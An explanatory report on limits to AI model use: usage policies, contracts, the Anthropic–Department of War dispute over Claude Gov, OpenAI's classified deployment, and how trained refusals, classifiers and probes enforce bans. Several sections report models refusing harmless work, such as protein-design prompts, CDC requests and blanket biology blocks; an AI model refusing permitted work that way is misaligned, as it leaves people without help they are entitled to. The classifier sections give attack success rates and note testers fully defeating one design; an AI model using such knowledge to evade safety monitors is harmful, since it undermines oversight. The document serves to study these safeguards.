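# Limits on how AI models may be used: contracts, technical enforcement, and pressure from customers and governments

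## Usage policies and the contracts that carry them

A usage restriction is a rule, set by the developer of an AI model, that bars customers from using the model in certain ways, such as designing weapons, running scams or tracking people without their consent. Most developers gather their restrictions in one document, the acceptable use policy, and make it binding through terms of service, a contract or a licence. Developers can also enforce some restrictions technically, by training the model to decline a request or running software that blocks the answer. A restriction backed only by the customer's promise and the legal remedies for breaking it is a contractual limit.

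The US military has used AI under limits of that kind. From March 2025, the Department of War (called the Department of Defense until that September) used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models made for national security customers. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses throughout: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The two sides later disagreed over these terms and went to court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that the policy for the department's work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technologically and could not directly see how the department used the model. If an official had used Claude Gov to monitor the private messages of a million Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it from someone else or not at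 all.

Whether bans like these hold depends a lot on how the customer became bound by them. This matters most when the customer has strong reasons to break them or get them removed.

### How a policy becomes binding

A usage policy posted on a website binds ordinary customers only through the terms of service they accept. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, "refer to and incorporate" the company's usage policies, so a firm that signs up accepts both. Anthropic has separate terms for individuals on its consumer plans and for businesses, and keeps its rules on use in another document. Keeping the rules separate lets a developer revise them without changing every contract.

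Two other kinds of document look similar and do different work. As Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, explains, a model card lists the uses a developer did and did not intend, but it is not an enforceable contract. A model behaviour policy governs what the model does, whereas an acceptable use policy governs what the user does. (Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.)

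Large customers can negotiate their own terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says the company may sign contracts that tailor restrictions to the mission and legal authority of certain government customers, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The Department of War's version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. OpenAI grants exceptions to individual partners, and its *Usage policies* (2026) limit each exception to the approved partner, use and conditions. Individual users cannot negotiate such terms. Outsiders usually cannot read the custom terms, so the public policy can be a poor guide to what a particular customer may do.

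Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run, so they have to put their restrictions in a copyright licence. Meta did this with Llama 2, and Klyman cites a count of more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face under the same licence. It is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model at all, and if it does not, the licence may have little legal basis. Klyman also reports an argument that, under one common family of licences, licensees have no duty to enforce the restrictions against downstream users, and the developer cannot sue those users either. Klyman still expected private companies to comply, because few legal departments want their company to be the test case.

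### From developer to end user

There are often several firms between an AI developer and the person using its model. The Department of War used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and it was these partners that agreed to the usage policy. Anthropic only supplied the model, either to the department or to a primary defence contractor. Other contractors sold products containing Claude to the government. In a March 2026 memorandum complaining about Anthropic, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, wrote that the terms of service were in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", which was one contract removed from the soldiers and analysts who used the model.

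Cloud providers, resellers and contractors can be intermediaries between a model's developer and its end users. A restriction reaches the end user only if each intermediary writes it into its agreement with the next party, and someone then has to check compliance. Passing on the text is easy. For example, Databricks, a data platform company, hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) on its documentation site.

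Enforcing the text is harder, because an intermediary usually has its own rules and sells models from many developers. Klyman took a list of 127 prohibited uses and calculated the share on which each pair of developers' policies agreed (both included the item or both left it out). Amazon Web Services distributed models from Anthropic and six other developers, including Amazon itself. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on less than 60% of the list. To enforce every developer's policy, Amazon Web Services would have had to apply several quite different sets of rules, or apply the strictest version of every rule to every model. Klyman found little evidence that intermediaries used the available filtering tools to enforce developers' policies.

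Both large developers have since added intermediaries to their rules. Anthropic's policy now expressly covers customers who get access through cloud providers and authorised resellers, as well as the end users of products that contain Claude. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required platforms to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. An app that only uses a model for its own features does not need approval under this rule. OpenAI learns from the approval process who the intermediary is, but not what the intermediary's customers are doing.

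### Klyman's count of 2024

The comparison with Amazon comes from a wider survey. Klyman took an existing list of developers and looked for binding restrictions in each one's terms of service, then in its main model's licence, then in any separate document the terms or licence referred to. Klyman found policies from 30 developers as of April 2024, of which 19 were American and 12 published their main model's weights. Klyman then went through every policy line by line, recorded each distinct prohibited use to produce the list of 127, and marked which developers named which uses.

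The most common bans concerned misinformation and harassment, each in 26 of the 30 policies. Only seven policies explicitly prohibited weapons-related content, and only seven mentioned surveillance. Most of the policies therefore had no explicit rule on the two subjects that Anthropic and the Pentagon later fought over. Klyman recorded a ban only where the wording was nearly identical to the category, so the counts may miss bans that were worded differently. All 30 policies also prohibited unlawful content, which covers much that a developer did not spell out.

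Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibited uses. Open-weight developers prohibited more uses on average than closed developers, 24.5 against 20, although they are less able to find out what users do. Klyman offers several explanations, including that many developers copy standard licences and that a developer gives up little by adding a ban it cannot enforce.

Klyman found very little data on enforcement. In a set of transparency reports from 14 developers, ten disclosed some general details of how they enforced their policies, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman concluded that some firms might be publishing these policies as public relations. The survey is good evidence of what developers had written down by early 2024, but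 it could not show how customers behaved because almost nobody had published the data.

### What the large developers have changed since

Usage policies keep changing. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) renamed the policy and merged separate lists of prohibited uses and prohibited businesses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* (2025) added a section on breaking into computers and networks, in response to models that could act as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. The version in force, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), dates from 12 November. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and a new section on deceptive campaigns gathers bans that were previously in four places. State media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had been using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news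 sites.

The same revision loosened some rules. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, and that journalism is no longer on the list of high-risk uses.

OpenAI again requires some customers to get its approval first. According to the changelog attached to its policies, the company reviewed developers' applications until late 2022, when it replaced registration with monitoring. The policy in force since November 2026 forbids national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses unless OpenAI reviews and approves them. Approved customers must also accept its ban on mass domestic surveillance and its requirements on human judgement in the use of force.

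Disclosure has improved a little. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and regular reports are to begin in early 2027, though Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives a rate. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests breaking its election rules made up about 0.002%, which would be about five in a sample of that size. Anthropic could produce this figure because the conversations took place in its own consumer app, but it could not have produced any figure for the Department of War.

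### The kinds of protection

A developer has four main protections against forbidden use, and they depend on quite different things.

Before a model has any customers, developers filter the data it learns from and train it to decline certain requests. These refusals are part of the model, so they apply wherever it runs. They can also affect customers they weren't meant to restrict. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

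Real-time safeguards work while the customer is using the model. Many are classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that score requests or answers and can flag or block them. Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule, and the company lets some security and life sciences users apply for adjusted safeguards. A classifier helps the developer only if the developer can see the scores or act on them, and Anthropic could do neither on Claude Gov.

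A usage policy can restrict the purpose a model is used for, which software has trouble judging. Translating intercepted calls is the same task whether or not the police have a warrant. A contract can distinguish the two cases, and a company with lawyers will usually take notice. A policy also settles in advance who is to blame. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, require users to cover Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model, and Klyman sees acceptable use policies in general as a way to move responsibility from the developer to the user.

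Developers can penalize violations by suspending or terminating access. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) provided for warnings and adjusted safety settings; under the present policy the company may warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company traced some AI-generated social media posts to a wider operation promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel, and banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia. Such enforcement works only if the developer notices the user and controls the service. A banned user may also return under another name, though Anthropic's policy forbids this.

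### Three ways a limit can fail

A customer can break a limit without the developer knowing, which is the danger in the Claude Gov case and whenever someone runs downloaded weights on their own machines. A lack of complaints is then the developer's only evidence that the customer is complying, and it is weak evidence.

A developer can also detect a breach and not act on it. Enforcement takes staff and may lose the developer a large account, and Klyman noted that companies had been shrinking the teams that do this work. Google's report of no enforcement actions is consistent with this failure, but also with Google having detected no breaches or having had none to detect. Even a question about how a powerful customer uses a model can harm the developer. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, an Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor that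 the department took as questioning Claude's use in a military operation. Michael cited no attempt by Anthropic to stop that use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed that the company had no objection. Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems.

A limit can also fail because the developer rewrites it under pressure. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop two. Better monitoring would not prevent this kind of failure, because the customer complies fully once the rule is gone. The reason for a change may also not be clear from the policy's text. Klyman cites reports that OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January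 2024 to make room for military partnerships. In the changelog, OpenAI describes that month's revision as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service.

Loosening a usage policy can fix a rule that was too broad. Llama 2's policy, for example, barred uses related to operating "heavy machinery" that present a risk of death or injury, but didn't define the term. Klyman thought a robotics company could plausibly have broken this rule by turning spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Loosening a rule is a failure when the developer still believes the use is dangerous but gives in because of what the customer can offer or threaten.

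## What a developer can see and stop after delivery

To enforce a usage restriction, a developer may need to learn that a customer is breaking it, stop the use, and penalize the customer afterwards. A developer can have some of these abilities without the others. A classifier can block a request for a nerve agent recipe without anyone at the company hearing about it. A developer may also learn from a newspaper story about a breach that ended months earlier. It is then too late to stop the use, but the developer can still close the account, sue, or refuse to sell the customer its next model.

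A developer can penalize a customer for a breach only if it learns of the breach, but software can block requests automatically. A developer that can't see what its customer is doing therefore has only automatic protections, and it may not have many of those if the customer controls the machines.

A developer can switch off a model it hosts for everybody, but it can't switch off a copy inside a military network or on a stranger's hard drive. Hale (2026), in *'Way out of line'*, reported that Anthropic had pulled two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a US government order on foreign access. It pulled them for all users, including people the order didn't cover.

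### Who holds each ability

Here is who can see how a model is used, and who can stop that use, in seven kinds of deployment. A developer interface is a connection that lets a firm's own software send requests to the model.

| Deployment | Who can learn of a use | Who can stop it | Who can impose a cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The developer | The developer | The developer, by suspending or closing the account |
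| Developer interface | The developer sees the requests; the customer's firm knows the end users | The developer and the customer's firm | The developer against the firm; the firm against its end users |
| Service where no data are retained | The developer, while it processes the request; afterwards only the customer | The developer, with software that acts at once | The developer, if it kept a flag or hears from someone else |
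| Model resold by a cloud provider | The cloud provider, as far as it monitors; the developer, if the provider shares what it finds | The cloud provider; the developer, if the set-up gives it a switch | The cloud provider against the customer; the developer against the cloud provider |
| Classified network, as with Claude Gov | The customer and its contractors | The customer and its contractors | The developer, by ending the contract or withholding new models, if it hears of the breach |
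| Device in the field | Whoever holds the device | Whoever holds the device | The developer or the device's maker, by withholding updates, if it hears of the breach |
| Downloaded weights | The user | The user | The developer, by suing under the licence, if it can find the user |

The table leaves out trained refusals, which stay in the model wherever it is deployed. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling on a parallel case, the majority at the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

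Use is easiest to monitor and stop in a consumer app, because the developer can read conversations, run classifiers on them and close accounts without anyone else's permission.

When customers use a model through a developer interface, the developer still sees the text of each request but may not know who typed it or why. A firm could divide a forbidden project into many requests that each look harmless. However, the developer can adjust what it blocks for each customer. For example, Anthropic gives qualifying security professionals classifiers that block less, giving up some of its power to stop a use in return for knowing more about the user.

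Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. A classifier can still score each request as it comes in, so the developer can keep the ability to stop a use, but it can't review past requests. Suppose a customer builds up a profile of one person from several hundred ordinary questions over a month. No single question would trip a classifier, and the developer would have no history in which to find the pattern. If the terms allow the developer to keep the classifier's scores without the text, it will know that something happened but will struggle to prove what the customer did.

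When a cloud provider resells a model, the provider deals with the customer and the developer depends on what the provider passes on. The developer can threaten to cut off the provider, but carrying out that threat may be expensive. The disclosure statement in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, names Google and Amazon Web Services as the two public companies that own 10% or more of its stock. Amazon Web Services also distributes Anthropic's models, so Anthropic would need a very serious complaint about how Amazon policed a customer before it cut off a company that is both a shareholder and a sales channel.

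A drone, vehicle or other device that runs the model on board may have no connection to the developer. The developer then learns nothing about its use unless the device later sends data back. When users download the weights themselves, the developer has no device maker to ask and can rely only on a licence whose legal force is doubtful.

### Claude Gov inside the Department of War

The fullest evidence concerns the classified network, because Anthropic and the government argued about it in court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its order of 27 August 2026.

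Claude Gov has a reduced version of commercial Claude's real-time safeguards. A monitoring safeguard records a risk score for prompts, but it can't intervene or affect how the model behaves, even when a prompt scores as extremely risky. Only people on the customer's side can read the scores, and Anthropic can't view the prompts either.

A deployed copy of Claude doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To fix a problem, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, whereas an ordinary software company can patch a program on a customer's machine. Cloud providers and the department test the replacement before it goes into use. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the department's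 feedback and requests.

Anthropic has most of its influence when it trains the model and agrees the terms, and almost none by the time anyone could break them. In its appeal brief, Anthropic says that for the department's uses it can influence how its models operate "only prior to operational deployment". It says there is "no back door or remote kill switch", its staff can't log into a department system to modify or disable a running model, and it can't operate or access any monitoring software there.

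Much of the technical detail comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a reason to play down its control, because the government's case against it was that it had too much. But the government had just as strong a reason to prove Ramasamy wrong. Emil Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might try to disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. By August, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and it had not rebutted evidence that the company had no technical means of control. That makes the evidence more reliable than a statement in a press release.

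In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit also asked both sides whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Michael submitted a new declaration listing ways the company could do so even after delivery, and it mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that these engineers would have access only if the department granted it, and would work under the department's oversight. If that is right, the engineers could help Anthropic with a problem the department already wants it to see, but they would be poorly placed to discover something the department would rather hide.

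The majority ruled for the department in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it answered the kill switch point by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the department can't go on using old versions forever. This argument concerns models Anthropic hasn't delivered yet, and training a new version doesn't let the company reach a copy already running. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, reports that Anthropic filed a further petition on 13 October. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

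### What Anthropic could still do about a breach

Without logs, Anthropic had to rely on what other people told it. It is documented as asking about a particular operation only once, in the executive's comment to a software vendor. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record identified the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026.

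The courts describe the conversation differently. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, about law or morality, or about something else. The D.C. Circuit majority described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use. Information that arrives this way is hard to act on because the developer may not know exactly what the customer did with the model.

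According to Michael, Anthropic's leadership said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two remaining bans. Michael took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. The arrangement would have been a weak means of enforcement, because Anthropic would have learned of a planned use only if the department called, and the model would have worked the same way if it hadn't.

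If Anthropic found out about a breach and could prove it, it could end its contracts, refuse to supply the next model, sue, or tell the public. None of these steps would switch off the copy already in use. When the government ended the relationship in February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months during the changeover.

Ending the relationship would also have cost Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A customer can expect a developer to hesitate to give up that much, especially when the developer can only partly document the breach.

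### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on the day Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published a day later and updated on 2 March, describes a very different set-up, in which the department gets the models only through the cloud. OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that it can update, and says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". If the department breaks the terms, OpenAI can terminate the contract.

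On paper, this gives OpenAI all three abilities. The classifiers could find a forbidden use and perhaps block it, the cleared staff could notice things that classifiers miss, and termination would hurt the customer if it has no copy of the model to keep. OpenAI argues that other companies had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. That is roughly accurate about monitoring on Claude Gov but less fair about training, because Claude Gov still had guardrails, though they differed from the commercial model's.

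What a developer can see and stop depends on who operates the monitoring software, who can read its output and whether it can interrupt the model. Whether the model runs in the cloud matters less. The department also used Claude Gov through partner platforms, and third-party cloud providers tested the model before it went into use, but neither gave Anthropic any view of what was happening.

OpenAI also says that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on an "edge device", meaning hardware in the field, such as a drone. This is a good argument about weapons that must work without a connection, for example because an enemy is jamming the signal. It is weaker for weapons that stay connected, because a model in a data centre could still pick out a target and send an order to fire, as long as the link held and OpenAI's other safeguards didn't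 prevent it.

The update of 2 March added a limit that should be easier to police than a ban on domestic surveillance. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Checking compliance requires knowing which organisations have accounts. With a surveillance ban, somebody has to know why an analyst is asking about a particular person, and the prompt may not include the reason.

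Outsiders can confirm very little of this. They can read OpenAI's description and the contract clauses it chose to publish, which critics have found narrower than the red lines. Those clauses cover what the department may do, but none mentions classifiers, cleared staff or OpenAI's right to run its own safety software, so the public has only the company's word that the contract guarantees these things.

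OpenAI also doesn't specify in its account whether the classifiers can block an answer or only flag it, who reads the flags, or whether the cleared staff see live use or mostly help with setup. How well the arrangement works depends on these details. In addition, a cleared employee who learns of a classified breach generally can't describe it to colleagues who lack clearance, and those colleagues may include the people deciding whether to end the contract.

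Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later obtained. He runs OpenAI's main rival and had just lost the department's business to it, so his assessment isn't independent. OpenAI's account of its own safeguards isn't independent either. The evidence on Claude Gov is better than that on OpenAI's system because a hostile party had the chance to challenge it in court. OpenAI may well have much more control than Anthropic had, but nobody outside the arrangement has tested this.

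### When a breach pays

A customer deciding whether to break a restriction might weigh what it would gain against what it would risk. Let G be the gain from the forbidden use, p the chance that the developer discovers it, and L the loss the customer suffers if that happens. The breach pays when

G > p × L

or, put another way, when the chance of discovery is below G ÷ L. Take some invented numbers. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 40, the breach pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. The developer therefore has to push that chance above 25% to deter the customer. Here is what happens as discovery becomes less likely, still with invented numbers:

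| Chance of discovery | Expected loss when L is 40 | Customer's net gain | Loss that would cancel out the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| 25% | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 10% | 4 | 6 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 9.6 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 9.96 | 10,000 |

As the chance of being caught falls towards zero, the penalty needed to deter a customer from breaking the contract grows without limit, and at zero no penalty is large enough.

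A developer can withdraw its product and sue for damages, but it can't escalate further by fining a government department or sending anyone to prison. Losing the product hurts a customer less when it can buy a good alternative. In the meeting of 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but also told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Lawfare reports that xAI, which makes the Grok models, quickly agreed to supply them with no restrictions.

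Discovery is also harder than it looks when expressed as a single number. Somebody has to notice the use, the news has to reach the developer, and the developer has to establish that the use broke the terms and be willing to act. If each of these four steps had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time, which is far too low to deter anyone under the invented numbers above.

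The power to stop a use also helps, because it reduces what the customer can gain from a breach. If a classifier blocks enough of the forbidden work to cut the gain from 10 to 2, a breach is worthwhile for the customer only if the chance of discovery is below 5%, so fairly poor detection may be enough. If OpenAI's classifiers work as the company describes, they would both reduce the gain and make discovery more likely. On Claude Gov, only the model's trained refusals could reduce the gain, and the software did not alert Anthropic to breaches.

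A developer may still learn how its model is used on a classified network, because someone involved may leak the information. Large programmes are far more likely to leak than one-off operations. If each month of a secret surveillance programme carried a 1% chance of a leak that reached the developer, the chance of at least one such leak would pass 25% after 29 months. Secrecy laws reduce these chances, since an official who exposes a classified programme may go to prison.

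The condition leaves out customers who don't want to break the rule, or who keep their promises for other reasons. A customer with nothing to gain from breaking a restriction will follow it even if the developer could never discover a violation. Anthropic pointed out in its brief that Hegseth had never claimed any intention to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic mass surveillance. Officials also have to consider their own lawyers and the laws that bind them, and may be reluctant to approve something that a signed agreement forbids.

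If the department could break Anthropic's terms without Anthropic knowing, and cared only about being caught, it could have left the two bans in the contract and ignored them. Instead it spent months negotiating and then threatened the company. One possible reason is that the department takes its contracts seriously and felt bound even by an unenforceable promise. But Hegseth had also ordered in January that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term, so the department may have been unwilling to make an exception for one supplier. It may also have worried that Claude would refuse a task or that Anthropic would start an argument in the middle of an operation.

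The court records don't show how much each of these reasons mattered. Still, the department's behaviour is some evidence that the promise had an effect, because a customer planning to break the terms in secret would have found it easier to sign them.

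## What refusals and classifiers can enforce

A contract can include any rule, but software can enforce only rules that can be checked against what the model reads and writes. A developer can add classifiers in its own service, but on a classified network like Claude Gov's, it may have only the model's trained refusals. These tools have become good at blocking instructions for weapons, but they are poorly suited to enforcing the two bans that Anthropic and the Department of War fought over.

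### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text, using a huge amount of writing. At that stage it may continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Each example slightly adjusts the model's weights to make similar replies more likely. Later, people or other models grade the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common.

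A trained model's tendency to refuse comes from the same weights that let it translate or write code, not from a list of forbidden topics. The developer therefore can't specify exactly which requests it will refuse, and two wordings of the same question may get different responses.

Models often refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. According to the paper, training a model to reject more of the harmful requests may also make it refuse more questions like this.

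The wording of training examples affects which requests a model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared examples that contained a plain refusal, a reason for refusing, or both. Models trained on reasons alone answered more of the harmless requests that looked harmful. Perhaps models learn to associate a stock refusal with alarming words, whereas giving a reason requires them to address the request itself. The study also counted an answer as a refusal if it sounded helpful but left out the core information, and users could easily miss this kind of refusal.

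### How a classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic builds its classifiers. Researchers write a "constitution", here a set of rules describing what the model may and may not help with. A language model generates sample requests and answers, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden, and the researchers train the classifier on them. They then choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags or blocks text. A lower threshold catches more forbidden requests but also flags more harmless ones.

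In the first version, one classifier scored the user's request and another scored Claude's answer as it appeared, so the system could cut an answer off partway. *Exstill* (2026), which summarises results from several developers, reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

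In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system to make it cheaper to run and harder to defeat. Their classifier scores each answer together with the request that led to it. A cheap first check covers all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier.

The cheap check is a linear probe. While a model produces an answer, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations, and the probe turns these into a score:

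p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers the probe learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, a probe takes about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of one), against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it. If the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

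In this comparison of the designs, a serious failure is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
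| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last design ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, recording what it would have refused. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic estimates that the design uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run one of its larger models.

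The reduction in computation is the most convincing result. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but when they rebuilt and recalibrated the older design, its rate was only 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new design. The lowest failure rate is based on a single serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is worse than the older design's measured rate. Skilled testers outside the paid testing programme completely defeated the third design, though only with substantial effort.

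Google has had similar savings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that decides the clear cases and passes those that score between two thresholds to a language model. *Exstill* reports that the probe passed on about 8% of traffic and that the combination outperformed the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The researchers had the most trouble getting a probe that worked on short inputs to work on long ones. A cascade also can't catch a harmful exchange that the first check misses, because the stronger classifier never examines it.

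Monitoring a model's tool use still takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by its Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour, and *Exstill* notes that OpenAI describes the computing power required as significant.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over traffic mostly unrelated to weapons. People whose work is close to a forbidden subject are refused far more often. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about designing proteins, which is routine work in drug research. Each group of three prompts set the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict controls. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95% across models.

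A model that refuses often isn't necessarily good at telling these targets apart. The researchers measured that ability with Youden's J:

J = share of highest-risk prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the highest-risk prompts.

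J is an imperfect measure of good judgement, because even the highest-risk prompts described legitimate research and a sensible model might answer some of them. The researchers therefore wrote 15 more prompts that openly asked for help with something harmful. All four Claude models refused these every time, while models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek almost never did.

In the main test, 99.8% of Claude's refusals had the same coded reason. Weidener and colleagues took this as a sign that the refusals came more from Anthropic's service than from the model's weights. When they varied the general instructions given to five models, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by between 27 and 87 points for the other three. Customers usually write those instructions, so if a developer relies on trained refusals alone, whether the model refuses may depend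 heavily on how the customer sets it up.

Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model, because it didn't want to delay the release for everyone else. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that around 5% of ordinary requests set off one of the model's safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% if blocked answers counted as failures.

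In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Fable 5 still wouldn't handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't use it for much of their research.

The US government has pushed for stricter safeguards as well as looser ones. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that, three days after Fable 5's public launch, the Commerce Department issued an order that made Anthropic withdraw it. According to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, officials feared that users could get around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons. Anthropic replied that other models could do the same things. Only months earlier, the Department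 of War had demanded fewer restrictions on its own model.

### Bans on content and bans on purpose

Some bans concern content that appears in the request or the answer. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asks for it, so a classifier can enforce a ban on it without knowing anything about the user. Other bans, such as those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, concern the purpose of a request or the larger system in which the customer uses the answer.

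Anthropic gives two examples of why good and bad uses of biology are hard to tell apart. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and researchers developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. At launch, Anthropic blocked the whole subject. This meant judging only the content of a request, which is much easier than judging its purpose, but it also blocked many harmless users.

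Surveillance is harder to prevent with refusals and classifiers. Suppose an official asks a model to summarise one person's records, including past addresses, jobs, travel and known contacts. A benefits office or a court might have a good reason to ask. If a government sends the same request for 50 million people and puts the summaries in a searchable database, it has built a surveillance system. A classifier that scores each request separately will give all 50 million requests the same low score.

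Counting requests would show the scale, but a tax authority also handles records on tens of millions of people. Telling the two apart requires knowing where the records came from, what legal authority the agency had, and who could search the results, none of which has to appear in a prompt. If an official asked the model to design the whole database, the request might reveal the plan, and a refusal could be useful. But the agency's own engineers could design it, and the model would receive only the ordinary-looking summaries.

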